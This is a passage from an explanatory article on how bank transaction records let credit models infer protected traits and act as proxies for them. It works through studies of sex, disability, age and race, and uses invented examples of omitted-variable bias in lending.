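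The benefit payment alone cannot explain the model's accuracy. A yes-or-no feature that is true of 48% of one group and 8% of the other has an AUC of 0.70 by itself. The increase from 0.70 to 0.917 came from the other features, including fashion, pet insurance, "buy now, pay later" loans, gambling and the TV licence, each with an importance of about 0.01. A lender that deleted benefit payments from its data could therefore probably still predict sex better than chance, although the study did not test how well.

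The result for sex is the most convincing of the four, because the lender had recorded applicants' sex independently of the transactions and the model's most important input came from the bank account. The result for parenthood is weaker, because its label comes from the benefit payments and its most important input, at 0.489, was the applicant's sex, which a lender may be barred from using. Living with parents came second, at 0.077, and spending on children and school third, at 0.064. The AUC of 0.917 therefore overstates what a lender could learn about parenthood from spending alone.

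Disability was also hard to measure, because the study identified it from disability payments. Only 8% of the applicants received them, whereas more than a fifth of working-age adults have a disability, according to the British government's Family Resources Survey. The study counted people as not disabled if their condition didn't qualify them for a benefit or they never applied. Some of the 8% may not be disabled either. Being a carer was the most important input for predicting disability, with an importance score of 0.253. Carers in the sample received an average of £275 a month in disability payments, compared with £370 for those the study counted as disabled. Kim and colleagues suggest that many carers collect the money for the person they look after, but the transaction labels were too ambiguous to distinguish these payments from people's own benefits.

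A model with a high AUC can also be wrong about most of the people it labels as disabled. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the random forest correctly flagged about 83% of the applicants with disability payments and wrongly flagged about 23% of the rest. In 1,000 applicants, that is 67 correct flags and 212 false ones, so only about one flagged person in four received the payments. These errors offer some privacy but much less protection against unfair treatment, since a lender that marked down everyone with a flag would mark down disabled applicants more than three times as often as others. The accuracy for sex was 81.5%, which looks modest beside the 74% that anyone could achieve by answering "woman" every time. That comparison somewhat understates the model's performance, because the researchers trained it on equal numbers of women and men.

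These applicants were also an unusual group. They worked mostly in the public sector, wanted a small loan from a lender that asked for no credit score, and were poorer than average. Two-thirds of them were overdrawn at some point in more than half of all months. Kim and colleagues reasonably present this as an opportunity to study people for whom models fitted to the majority tend to work badly, but the same features might reveal sex more or less accurately among other groups, such as mortgage applicants. Benefits would make up less of the record for people on higher incomes, but these people also make more optional purchases, which may reveal more than rent and groceries.

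At a European Banking Authority workshop in Paris in November 2024, Abildgren (2024), the discussant from Denmark's central bank, called the work one of the first to provide solid evidence on the problem. He also asked the researchers what data and research design would establish causation. Causation matters for their findings on financial vulnerability, where it is unclear whether gambling leads to bounced payments or the other way round. It matters much less for predicting traits, because a lender can use a correlation, such as the one between buying pet insurance and being female, deliberately or by accident, whatever its cause.

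### Five clusters and a simulated lender

A lender can sort its customers by a protected trait without trying to predict that trait. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this with clustering, which marketing departments use to divide customers into types. They compressed the financial features, which did not include sex or age, into 15 summary dimensions that retained 78% of the variation. They then used the k-means algorithm, which groups people to keep them as close as possible to their group's average. Two standard checks supported using five clusters.

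| Cluster, with the researchers' name for it | Share of applicants | Women (rounded) | Child payments, monthly average | Average balance | Days overdrawn a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Credit User | 19.4% | 70% | £0 | £74 | 8.1 |
| 2. Financially Resilient | 15.9% | 50% | £0 | £103 | 7.7 |
| 3. Financially Secure | 19.0% | 80% | £95 | £662 | 0.9 |
| 4. Young and Challenged | 16.7% | 60% | £1 | £52 | 6.8 |
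| 5. Beneficiary | 29.1% | 100% | £187 | £89 | 7.7 |

Cluster 5 consists almost entirely of women, though the algorithm had no information on sex. Child payments explain much of this. Applicants who received them got an average of £195 a month, so cluster 5's average of £187 suggests that nearly all its members were recipients. Cluster 3's average of £95 suggests that about half its members were, while clusters 1, 2 and 4 had hardly any recipients. In effect, the algorithm put most recipients, who tended to run out of money, in cluster 5, and the rest, who kept a healthy balance, in cluster 3 with people who received no child payments. The clusters are therefore better evidence about direct markers than about spending habits. They also differ by age, with clusters 1 and 4 the youngest and clusters 2 and 3 the oldest.

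Kim and colleagues highlight clusters 3 and 5, where the average monthly salaries were £1,825 and £1,298 but disposable income was nearly the same, at £878 and £824, because benefits made up the difference. A lender that counted only wages would see a large gap between the groups and mark down cluster 5, which consists almost entirely of mothers. At least in the United States, the law addresses whether lenders may ignore benefit income. The example also shows that a direct marker of a trait can help an applicant, so removing every entry that reveals a trait would sometimes harm the people it is meant to protect.

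The 2024 version of the study, Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos's *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and AI for the Disadvantaged*, adds a test closer to a lending decision. The researchers estimated two of the vulnerability indicators without using protected characteristics as inputs, then ranked applicants by the results, as a lender would rank them by credit score. In this simulation, which they presented at a conference in Frankfurt in December 2025, an imaginary lender accepts the best 20% of applicants, for instance those with the highest estimated probability of having no returned direct debits. If outcomes were equal, it would accept 20% of every group, but Kim and colleagues still report "substantial disparities" for protected groups.

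Group averages suggest that a rule based on returned direct debits would disadvantage carers, people with child or disability payments and, to a lesser extent, women. Kim and colleagues found that carers averaged 1.10 returned debits a month, people with disability payments 1.05, people with child payments 0.99 and women 0.87. The cluster averages imply a figure of about 0.84 for the whole sample. Applicants over 60 had the fewest, at 0.54, but those under 22 had only slightly more, at 0.57, so the rule would not simply favour the old over the young. These averages are only a rough guide, because a lender that accepts one applicant in five chooses from the top of the ranking, where returned debits are rare in every group.

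The disparities in the simulation do not show that the model relied on proxies. Carers had more returned debits than other people, so even a perfect forecast of returned debits would put fewer of them in the top 20%. A returned debit is also not a default, and the applications were too recent for the researchers to see who repaid. Kim's doctoral thesis, *Double-edged sword of AI & big data*, is based on this work and includes a second empirical study, which adds records of default after lending and considers people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, such as disabled mothers.

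### Race, age and personality

The Edinburgh data on the lender's applicants don't include race, so they can't show how well a bank statement reveals it. Kim and colleagues repeat Hurley and Adebayo's point that where people shop for groceries can help someone infer their race. The warning is plausible but comes without a measurement.

Surveys of American consumers come closest to measuring how well spending reveals these characteristics. In *Coming Apart?* (2018), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Emir Kamenica defined the cultural distance between two groups by how reliably a machine-learning model could tell which group a person belonged to. They measured it separately for what people buy, what they watch and read, how they spend their time and what they believe. In 2016, knowing only whether someone owned an iPhone was enough to guess correctly 69% of the time whether that person was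 in the top or the bottom quarter of incomes. Bertrand and Kamenica also found that the difference in consumer behaviour between white and non-white respondents had grown somewhat since the early 1990s, while most of the other distances they studied had stayed broadly constant.

*Conspicuous Consumption and Race* (2009), by the economists Kerwin Kofi Charles, Erik Hurst and Nikolai Roussanov, suggests that broad spending categories can carry some of this information. In the US government's expenditure survey, Black and Hispanic households spent about 30% more on visible goods (clothing, jewellery and cars) than white households with similar resources. The economists traced much of the difference to the average income of the group around a household. People of any race spent more on visible goods where that average was lower, so the pattern can indicate race even though it is not unique to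 any race.

It is unclear how far these results apply to bank records. Bertrand and Kamenica's survey covered particular products and brands, but Nora's statement shows only that she spent $126 on groceries, not what she bought. A bank statement does, however, record the merchant, date and exact amount of each payment over many months. Checkout lenders such as Affirm have some of both kinds of information, because they know which item the customer is buying. Merchant names may well reveal race better than spending categories do, particularly in segregated cities where people shop close to home, but any AUC figure would be a guess without a study that links bank records to recorded race.

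There is direct evidence that transactions reveal age, and it comes from the kind of model that the largest lenders have begun to adopt. In *CoLES* (2022), Dmitrii Babaev and colleagues trained a neural network on the card transactions of a Russian bank's customers, using only the date, the amount and a coded type of purchase. The network learned to recognise whether two stretches of transactions belonged to the same person, and it received no information about age. A second model then used the network's summaries to assign customers to one of four age groups, and was right about 64% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Features designed by hand did almost as well. A lender that builds a general-purpose model of its customers' behaviour should therefore expect the model's internal summaries to contain information about age, even if the lender never supplies customers' ages.

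Other traits are much harder to infer from spending. Joe Gladstone, Sandra Matz and Alain Lemaire matched two million spending records from bank accounts with personality questionnaires completed by 2,193 of the account holders. In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred From Spending?* (2019), they reported an average correlation of only 0.15 between predicted and measured scores on the five standard dimensions of personality. For materialism, which has a more obvious connection with shopping, it was 0.33. Bank records evidently reveal most about traits that determine which payments someone receives or what they need to buy.

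### From predicting a trait to using it

A model trained to predict default weights its features differently from one trained to predict sex, even if both use the same bank statements. Child payments strongly predict sex, but if people who receive them repay as often as otherwise similar people who don't, giving the payments weight won't improve a credit model's predictions. Like Nora's gift to the parish, the payments can then reveal a trait without affecting the score.

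In the Edinburgh study, the traits that the researchers could predict so well from the account contributed little to predicting money trouble. In the 2023 paper, Kim and colleagues included personal traits among the inputs to their models of financial vulnerability, so the models could have used sex or parenthood directly. For each of the six indicators, the researchers list the eight most important features. Sex appears only on the list for heavy gambling, with an importance of 0.045, and having a child appears on none. Being a carer is on the list for overdrafts, but its importance is only 0.014, compared with 0.211 for returned direct debits.

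This is only partly reassuring, because a model can make no use of a trait and still give weight to something that stands in for it. Grocery spending has an importance of 0.021 in predicting who can't absorb a £100 shock, and the applicants with child or disability payments spent more on groceries than most. The model may be using a large grocery bill as an expense that leaves less money in the account or as a sign of who the shopper is, and the importance figures alone don't show which.

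## How a stand-in for a protected trait gains weight in a credit score

When a credit model gives weight to an input such as grocery spending, statisticians can split that weight into a part due to the input itself and a part due to a correlated trait missing from the data. They call the second part omitted-variable bias. It can arise even if the lender is not prejudiced and every record is correct.

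### What an input borrows from a missing trait

Suppose that default depends on a permitted input and on a protected trait:

y = a + b·x + c·z + e

Here y is 1 for default and 0 for repayment, x is the input and z is the trait. The coefficient b is the difference x makes to y among people with the same z, and c is the difference z makes to y among people with the same x. The term e covers everything else and, for simplicity, is assumed to be unrelated to x and z.

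The lender leaves out z and fits a straight line to x alone. The slope of the best-fitting line is cov(x, y) / var(x), where the covariance measures how far two quantities move together and the variance measures how much one of them varies. Replacing y with the right-hand side of the equation breaks the covariance into pieces. The constant a and the remainder e contribute nothing, b·x contributes b × var(x), and c·z contributes c × cov(x, z). Dividing by var(x) gives:

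fitted weight on x = b + c × cov(x, z) / var(x)

When x and z are both yes-or-no facts, the fraction at the end is how much more common the trait is among people with x than among people without it. The borrowed part is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. Nora's gift to her parish is evidence of her religion, but its weight has no borrowed part if c is zero.

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people apply for credit. In group A 5% of people default, and in group B 10% do. A particular shop's customers include 20% of group A and 60% of group B. Within each group, the shop's customers default at the same rate as everyone else.

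| | Customers | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Members of A | 200 | 800 |
| Defaults among them (5%) | 10 | 40 |
| Members of B | 600 | 400 |
| Defaults among them (10%) | 60 | 40 |
| Default rate, both groups together | 8.75% | 6.67% |

A model without group membership therefore estimates that the shop's customers have a risk 2.08 percentage points higher than other people's. The formula gives the same answer. Shopping there has no effect of its own, so b is zero, and c is 5 percentage points. Members of B make up 75% of the customers and 33.3% of other people, a difference of 0.417, and 0.417 × 5 is 2.08.

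Checking the model on new applicants from the same population wouldn't reveal a problem, because 8.75% of the shop's customers do default. A larger sample would only make the lender surer of that figure. Yet the model assigns a risk of 8.75% to a customer from A whose actual risk is 5%, and 6.67% to a member of B who shops elsewhere and whose actual risk is 10%. If the lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 8%, it turns away 60% of B and 20% of A because of where they shop, which doesn't predict repayment within either group.

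The average scores of the two groups differ much less than their default rates. The model predicts an average risk of 7.92% for B and 7.08% for A, a gap of 0.83 points, or one-sixth of the true gap of 5 points. One-sixth is also the square of the correlation (0.41) between using the shop and belonging to B. The two match because, when the inputs of a linear model act purely as proxies, the model recovers a share of the group difference equal to the share of variation in group membership that the inputs explain. Other things being equal, a model built on data that predicts the trait better will therefore recover more of the trait's effect.

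### The same disparity from three different inputs

The shop is a pure proxy, because all its weight in the score comes from its link to group membership. Another input that is split just as unevenly between the groups could be a real sign of risk, or a mixture of the two. The table below gives an invented example of each. In every row, 20% of A and 60% of B have the feature, and 5% of A and 10% of B default overall.

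| Input | Default rate in A, with and without it | Default rate in B, with and without it | Weight if the model omits group | Weight if the model includes group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a certain shop (pure proxy) | 5% and 5% | 10% and 10% | 2.08 points | 0 |
| Irregular pay (mixture) | 9% and 4% | 12% and 7% | 6.25 points | 5 points |
| Repeated overdrafts (real risk signal) | 15% and 2.5% | 15% and 2.5% | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |

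In the overdraft row, group membership doesn't help predict default once the lender knows who is overdrawn. Group B has more defaults because more of its members run out of money. Of the 6.25 points for irregular pay, 5 reflect its own link to default and 1.25 come from its correlation with group membership.

A lender can't tell which of these inputs are proxies by counting how many people in each group have them, because the counts are the same for all three. Comparing the groups' average predicted risk is misleading. The gap is 0.83 points with the shop, 2.5 with irregular pay and 5 with overdrafts, so it is widest for the one input that gains no weight from standing in for the protected trait. A lender that looked for proxies by removing the input that widened the gap most would remove overdrafts and keep the shop.

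### Refitting the model in a neutral setting

The modeller can distinguish the three inputs by refitting the model so that none of them can gain weight by standing in for the trait. One way is to add the trait itself as an input, and another is to fit the model to members of one group only. Either way, the shop's weight falls to zero, the overdraft weight does not change and the weight on irregular pay falls by a fifth. The modeller then scores everyone as though they belonged to the same group and compares the new scores with the old.

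Comparing scores matters more than comparing weights when a model has many inputs. Several proxies can share the weight that comes from standing in for a protected trait, so that each looks harmless, and a model made of decision trees doesn't have a single weight for each input.

In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) treat the problem of ZIP codes standing in for race as ordinary omitted-variable bias. They use this reasoning to develop a way of building models that removes proxy effects and loses less accuracy than banning the disputed inputs would.

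Federal Reserve economists Robert Avery, Kenneth Brevoort and Glenn Canner ran the test on credit bureau data in *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (2012). They took a random sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit records from June 2003 and looked up the same people again in December 2004. The Social Security Administration supplied most people's age and sex, and their race where they had stated it. The main analysis covered the 232,467 people who had two commercial scores available.

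Commercial score formulas are secret, so the economists wrote an algorithm that imitates how the industry builds its scores. It selected from 312 characteristics of a credit record and fitted separate logistic models for people with very few accounts, people with clean records and people with serious past problems. The models predicted who would fall at least 90 days behind on a new or existing account over the 18 months. The economists converted these predictions into ranks from 0 to 100, and each demographic group's average was generally within two points of its average on the commercial scores.

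They then refitted the models in eight neutral settings, two for race, three for sex and three for age. One race setting used only white people, and the other used everyone but added race as an input.

| Group | Average score, ordinary model | Change in the neutral settings |
|---|---|---|
| White (non-Hispanic) | 54.2 | +0.13 to +0.15 |
| Black | 25.7 | +0.07 to +0.10 |
| Hispanic | 37.9 | +0.12 to +0.15 |
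| Men | 49.2 | −0.05 to +0.06 |
| Women | 50.2 | −0.04 to +0.01 |
| Under 30 | 32.4 | −0.45 to −0.34 |
| 62 and over | 67.7 | +1.21 to +1.39 |

The gap of more than 28 points between Black and white people moved by less than a tenth of a point. If the characteristics had got much of their weight from a link with race, the scores of Black people should have risen noticeably in a model fitted to white people alone. The economists also reran the whole procedure, including the choice of characteristics, in each setting, in case the ordinary model had left out a useful characteristic because of its link with race or sex. The only clear candidate was the number of credit inquiries. All three sex-neutral models used it for people with past problems, while the ordinary model did not, but it made no meaningful difference to the scores of men or women.

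For age, by contrast, the economists traced the changes in the model for people with clean records to a single characteristic, the average age of a person's accounts. Moving from 16–33 months, the most common range among people under 30, to 110–152 months, the most common among people 62 and over, multiplied the odds of good repayment by about 2.1 in the ordinary model and 2.6 in the age-neutral ones (adding 0.72 and about 0.97 to the log-odds).

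The part of a weight that comes from standing in for a protected trait can be negative. Avery, Brevoort and Canner found that account age predicts repayment better among people of the same age than among people of different ages, so leaving age out of the model weakened the weight on account age. As a result, older people's scores were slightly too low and younger people's slightly too high. One might expect the reverse, since older people have older accounts and also repay better. Recent immigrants, whose US credit records are short whatever their age, also gained from the distortion, and their average score fell by 0.6 to 0.7 points in the age-neutral models. The economists thought the effect too small to justify banning a highly predictive characteristic.

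The Federal Reserve concluded that it had found little or no evidence of disparate impact by race, but it used the term in an unusual way. It counted a characteristic as having a disparate impact only if some of that characteristic's predictive power came from acting as a proxy. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) notes that the Fed acknowledged a "differential effect" of credit scores and relied on its own definition of a proxy to deny disparate impact. The Fed's evidence puts bureau characteristics close to the overdraft row in the invented examples. It doesn't establish why Black people's records look worse, and a history of costlier loans or lower limits would pass the Fed's test as long as it predicted default equally well within each group.

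### Rebuilding a trait from combinations

The Fed's models had little scope to use unusual patterns as a stand-in for race. Each used about ten characteristics, gave points based on the range a person fell into on each, and added up the points. More flexible models can also give weight to combinations of characteristics, which can indicate a protected trait even when no single characteristic does.

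Suppose half of each group is paid weekly, and half of each group does most of its shopping at weekends. Neither habit alone helps predict who belongs to B. But 80% of A have both habits or neither, and 80% of B have exactly one. The groups default at 5% and 10% as before, and the habits make no difference within either group. A logistic regression that gives each habit one weight will set both weights to zero, because people with either habit default at 7.5%, the same rate as people without it. A decision tree that splits on both habits finds default rates of 6% for people with both or neither and 9% for people with exactly one. The tree recovers part of the group difference from two inputs that, checked separately, show no link to group membership. Merrill's lending model seems to have done something similar with mileage and state.

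Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) call this triangulation in *Predictably Unequal?*. They distinguish it from flexibility, a more innocent reason why a better model can change outcomes for different groups. Flexibility is the capacity to fit relationships that a simpler model gets wrong.

A more flexible model can hurt a group without any inference about who belongs to it. Suppose borrowers are split equally among those with no savings, one month's spending saved and two months' spending saved, and their default rates are 12%, 3% and 2%. The best straight line through these figures predicts 10.7%, 5.7% and 0.7%. A model that can fit a curve will match all three rates, which raises the predicted risk of people with no savings and lowers that of people with one month's worth. If one group has a larger share of members without savings, its average predicted risk may well rise,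 even though savings do help predict default and the straight line understated how much they matter among borrowers with little saved.

One way to separate the two causes is to give the old, simple model each borrower's race and see how far its predictions change. That change is roughly what a model could produce by inferring race perfectly from other data. Any further change from moving to the flexible model must come from its better fit. Fuster and colleagues compared traditional and machine-learning models of default on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the new technology. In their simulation of a competitive market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between and within racial groups, and most of the change came from flexibility.

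This is good evidence that a flexible model can widen racial gaps while doing little to infer race. It's weaker evidence about bank statements, because a mortgage file describes the borrower's finances, the loan and the property, but doesn't list the shops, churches and daycare centres that a model could combine to infer race.

### Proxy discrimination that nobody intended

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, the law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) expect flexible models to make the problem much worse. They define proxy discrimination as a practice that looks neutral, harms a protected group disproportionately, and is useful to the firm at least partly because it does so. Redlining, in which lenders refused to serve Black neighbourhoods, was useful because it let them discriminate covertly. But a firm's practice can fit the definition even if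 the firm doesn't want to harm anyone. The lender in the shop example knows only that using the shop predicts default, and it does so solely because B's members use the shop more.

Prince and Schwarcz's main example is a life insurer that uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are more likely to have such a variant in the family. If the insurer could add genetic test results to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genes. Adding race instead would probably leave membership as predictive as before. Black customers would still bear most of the cost, but Prince and Schwarcz say this would not be proxy discrimination by race. The example runs the neutral-setting test twice, with a different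 trait as z each time, and shows that an input can only be a proxy for a particular trait.

Prince and Schwarcz argue that unintended proxy discrimination is "virtually inevitable" when the law bans the use of a trait that is directly predictive, by which they mean that no permitted data captures its predictive power more directly. Removing the obvious proxies won't help much, because training will then give weight to less obvious ones. They distinguish three ways in which a trait can be connected to the outcome:

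- In the causal case, the trait itself brings about the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease is their clearest example, and an insurer barred from using it could still pick up visits to a support group's website.
- In the opaque case, the trait stands in for a cause that nobody can yet measure well. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have had little data on care itself.
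- In the indirect case, the trait stands in for something measurable that happens to be missing. If a job requires height and the data omits it, a hiring model may infer sex from applicants' Netflix viewing, because men are taller on average.

Bank data may help in the indirect case. Suppose that B's higher default rate comes entirely from its members' overdrafts, as in the last row of the earlier table, and that within each group the shop's customers are overdrawn as often as everyone else. A lender that knows who uses the shop but has no account balances will give the shop 2.08 points. Once the lender adds overdrafts, the shop's weight drops to zero, without anyone being asked which group they belong to. If the lender had only a rough indication of who was overdrawn, the shop would keep some of its weight. Nora's statement shows both where she shops and when she is overdrawn, so switching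 to transaction data gives a model more potential proxies but also better measurements of the things they stand in for. Prince and Schwarcz accept that indirect proxy discrimination may decline as data improves, but they expect models to get better at finding substitutes for traits that are directly predictive.

Whether a stand-in inevitably gains weight depends on a factual question: does race or sex directly predict default once a lender has used everything else in the account? The Fed's results suggest that credit bureau characteristics gained hardly any weight by standing in for race, either because race added little to the prediction or because the characteristics were too weakly related to it. Critics have long made a similar claim about motor insurers, that they use credit information as a stand-in for income. Prince and Schwarcz call this plausible but cite a test of one insurer's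 data, which Schwarcz had worked on, that did not support it.

They also concede that identifying proxy discrimination in practice is "immensely difficult". For example, a life insurer's model that infers sex from social media activity would be picking up the effects of hormones (a causal link), the benefits of being someone's carer (an opaque link) and differences in smoking (an indirect link) all at once. This gives some support to the complaint that proxy use can't be told apart from legitimate prediction. *Impartial Predictive Modeling* describes the research literature as being at an impasse over which differences count as explainable and which as discrimination.

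The values of b and c depend on what else is in the equation. An analyst who adds race to the shop model may find that the shop's weight disappears and conclude that the shop was a proxy for race. Another analyst may add household wealth instead, get the same result, and conclude that the shop was a proxy for wealth. Both can be right about their own models. No regression can settle the dispute that follows, over whether wealth is a fair thing to measure when past discrimination helped determine who has it.

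Nora's daycare payments raise a similar difficulty. If they predict default equally well for mothers and fathers because they use up money, a sex-neutral model will not change their weight, and the test will classify them as a real signal. That won't reassure anyone who thinks it unfair that mothers more often end up paying for childcare. The test only checks whether a man and a woman with the same expenses get scores that partly reflect the average record of one sex, but that matters a good deal to applicants.

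### From bureau files to bank statements

A later version of the test shows how easily it can go wrong when each person's race is unknown. US lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask applicants their race, so Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, used the racial make-up of ZIP codes instead. They studied 497,949 people in North Carolina, using their March 2010 VantageScores, a widely used type of credit bureau score. A linear regression on the main inputs that VantageScore publishes explained about 75% of the variation in the scores.

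Sandy and colleagues refitted the regression on data from 71 ZIP codes where at least 97.1% of mortgage applicants were white. They then used it to predict scores in the ZIP codes with the highest shares of Black applicants. The average predicted score was 658.7, compared with 658.9 from the original regression, and they concluded that the inputs were unlikely to be proxies for race.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the regression predicts people's VantageScores rather than whether they repaid. VantageScore applies the same formula regardless of race, so a regression on the formula's inputs should find much the same weights in white ZIP codes as anywhere else. If some inputs got extra weight for standing in for race when the formula was fitted to past defaults, that extra weight would appear in both regressions and cancel out of the comparison. Avery, Brevoort and Canner avoided this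 problem by predicting repayment itself.

In a separate calculation, Sandy and colleagues found that people with the same listed inputs scored about 9 points lower, on a scale from 300 to 850, in a ZIP code that was 45.2% Black than in one that was 3.5% Black. The difference could come from inputs missing from the list, or from relationships that a straight line fits badly, so it isn't clear evidence of a proxy either.

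Both studies used bureau data. It is unclear whether anyone has run the neutral-setting test on transaction data with actual repayment as the outcome, and the Fed's reassuring result for race and sex may not carry over. Few of the Fed's 312 characteristics had a correlation above 0.05 with any racial group or with sex, and the strongest racial correlations, between past payment problems and being Black, were close to 0.1. Some correlations with age reached 0.4, and age was the trait for which the economists found a proxy effect. In the Edinburgh sample, the correlation between being a woman and receiving child payments was 0.36, much closer to the Fed's figures for age than to those for race.

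But a strong correlation is only one of the two factors in the formula. Sex mostly had little importance in the Edinburgh models of financial vulnerability, so stand-ins may have had little weight to gain from it, but those models did not predict default. To find out how much weight child payments or grocery bills gain from sex in a credit score, a lender would have to fit a model of default to account data with applicants' sex included, fit it again without it, and see whose scores changed.

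## Unequal incomes, balances and gaps in the record

A lender could refit its model in this way, find that no group's scores had changed, and still refuse one group far more often than another. Some groups have lower balances and miss payments more often, so they will get worse scores even from an accurate measure of risk. The outcome the lender chose to predict may also reflect some borrowers' creditworthiness better than others', and bank records cover some people's finances more fully than others'.

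### Balances, overdrafts and irregular pay

Researchers seldom know the race of the people whose bank accounts they study. To identify it, the JPMorgan Chase Institute, the bank's research arm, matched Chase accounts with voter registration records from Florida, Georgia and Louisiana, where voters report their own race. The match covered 1.8 million families in 2018. The median Black or Hispanic family took home about 70 cents for every dollar the median white family did, and the gaps in liquid assets (money a family can get at quickly) were twice as large. Black women's median liquid assets were 26% of white men's and 36% of white women's.

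After a job loss, Black families cut their everyday spending by 46 cents for each dollar of lost income, Hispanic families by 43 cents and white families by 28 cents. The difference disappeared once the Institute took families' savings into account. It estimated that Black and Hispanic families would need $5,000 to $6,000 in savings to keep up their usual spending through a job loss, but the median family in these groups had $1,000 to $1,500.

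*Wealth, Race, and Consumption Smoothing of Typical Income Shocks* (Ganong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used similarly matched Chase records to study smaller shocks. It looked at months when an employer changed pay across the whole firm, which excludes cases where someone chose to work less. When pay fell by 10%, Black households cut their spending by 2.9%, Hispanic households by 2.4% and white households by 2.0%. Households with the smallest reserves cut theirs by 3.9% and those with the largest by 1.2%. The gap between Black and white households was 0.9 percentage points overall, but 0.1 among households with similar reserves.

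Ganong and colleagues suggest treating this as evidence of neutrality, because households of different races with the same reserves react to the same shock in much the same way. If the same is true of loan repayment, which they did not measure, a low balance does indicate risk, and adding race to a model would barely change the weight given to balances. Using balances would still lower Black applicants' scores on average, because the median Black household in the United States has one-sixth of the liquid wealth of the median white household.

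Overdrafts and unpaid bills are also unevenly spread. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) reports on a national survey from October 2025.

| Group | Paid an overdraft fee in the past year (account holders) | Did not pay all bills in full last month | Have emergency savings for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8% | 10% | 61% |
| Black | 25% | 32% | 38% |
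| Hispanic | 17% | 25% | 43% |
| Asian | 5% | 12% | 68% |

If a lender refused everyone who had paid an overdraft fee in the past year, it would exclude a quarter of Black account holders and about one in twelve white ones. But overdraft fees don't simply become more common as income falls. Among account holders, 17% of those with incomes under $25,000 had paid one, compared with 20% of those with incomes between $25,000 and $50,000. Part of the reason may be that 21% of adults in the poorest group don't have an account.

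Income that changes from month to month can cause the same trouble even if the yearly total is adequate. In the Federal Reserve survey, 58% of self-employed people had variable incomes and 22% had struggled to pay bills because of this, compared with 28% and 10% of people who worked for someone else.

A gap in pay around childbirth also looks like instability. If a woman earns the same salary every month but takes three months of unpaid leave in a year, the share of months with pay, p, is 0.75. The variance of her monthly pay divided by the square of its mean is (1 − p)/p, so the volatility measure from the Edinburgh study simplifies to √(1 − p). Her score is 0.50, the average for carers in that study. A worker who lost a job and found another at the same salary three months later would also score 0.50. The woman on leave probably knew in advance when her pay would resume, but a lender that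 used only this score would miss that difference.

Mothers are also more likely than fathers to be out of paid work. Among parents living with children under 13, the Federal Reserve found that 37% of mothers and 18% of fathers were not working for pay, and 16% of mothers and 4% of fathers worked part time. A lender that requires a steady salary will therefore exclude more mothers than fathers, even if it removes every daycare payment from its data.

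The Edinburgh study found that benefits can make an income steadier as well as larger. In the Federal Reserve survey, 17% of retirees, many of whom live on Social Security and pensions, had incomes that varied from month to month, compared with 34% of other adults.

Some benefits come with rules that keep balances low. Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for poor people who are disabled or elderly, limits what recipients may own, and the Federal Reserve notes that such limits deter saving. Among adults with a disability, 40% had three months of emergency savings, compared with 60% of other adults. A disabled applicant with a low balance may well miss a payment if their car breaks down, but the balance is weak evidence of how carefully they manage money.

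Sending money to relatives also lowers the helper's balance. In the survey, 47% of adults under 30 had received help with an expense from someone outside their household in the past year. A model may treat $300 a month for a parent abroad as a fixed commitment like rent, or as optional spending that the sender could cut in a bad month. The right treatment probably varies between families, and a mistake would most affect groups where such support is common, such as recent immigrants.

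### The outcome that a model learns to predict

Lenders choose how late a payment must be to count as a default, and *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) points out that they sometimes combine several prediction targets. The choice can change how many people from each group they approve.

Suppose a lender makes small loans to 100 people with steady pay and 100 with uneven pay. It earns $150 on each repaid loan and loses $600 on each default. Some borrowers with uneven pay come back for a second loan, and 6% of second loans also end in default.

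| | Steady pay | Uneven pay |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with a bounced payment in the first three months | 10 | 30 |
| Borrowers who default on the first loan | 6 | 6 |
| Borrowers who repay and take a second loan | 0 | 47 |
| Lender's total profit | $10,500 | $15,435 |

A model that predicts bounced payments will rank people with steady pay above people with uneven pay. One that predicts default on the first loan will rank the two groups equally, and one that predicts profit will rank people with uneven pay higher. If immigrants or carers more often have uneven pay, their chances of approval depend on which of these outcomes the lender's model predicts.

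*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British high-cost lender that assigned first-time applicants to loan examiners by blind rotation. Because some examiners were more lenient than others, this assignment let the researchers estimate the profit from borrowers at the margin, those whom a lenient examiner would approve and a strict one would refuse. If examiners held every group to the same standard of profit, these borrowers would be equally profitable in each group. Instead, immigrants at the margin brought in £570 more in long-run profit than people born in Britain, nearly four times as much. Older applicants at the margin brought in £347 more than younger ones, while men and women did not differ.

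The bias against immigrants and older people disappeared when Dobbie and colleagues measured short-run default, the outcome the company used to judge its examiners. At the same level of expected long-run profit, immigrants and older people were more likely to default early, so an examiner who wanted a good record had a reason to refuse them. The human examiners' choices closely matched a data-based rule for minimising short-run default, so a model trained on that outcome would probably have refused many of the same applicants. The researchers estimated that basing lending decisions on a machine-learning prediction of long-run profit would eliminate the bias and raise profits per applicant by more than 21%.

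Profit is a doubtful measure of fairness, however. A high-cost lender's profit comes from what its customers pay, and a borrower who keeps taking out expensive loans can be very profitable without being better off. Training the model on profit would lead this lender to lend to more immigrants, whether or not the loans were good for them.

### Missing and misread transactions

Bank records are most complete for people who do everything through a bank. The Federal Reserve found that 13% of Black adults and 12% of Hispanic adults had no bank account, compared with 3% of white adults. People with accounts can also have incomplete records. In the previous year, 28% of Black adults had used a money order or cashed a check somewhere other than a bank, as had 18% of Hispanic adults and 8% of white adults. If Nora cashed her paycheck at a shop and bought a money order for the rent, her statement would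 still show the overdraft but not her wages or her most important bill.

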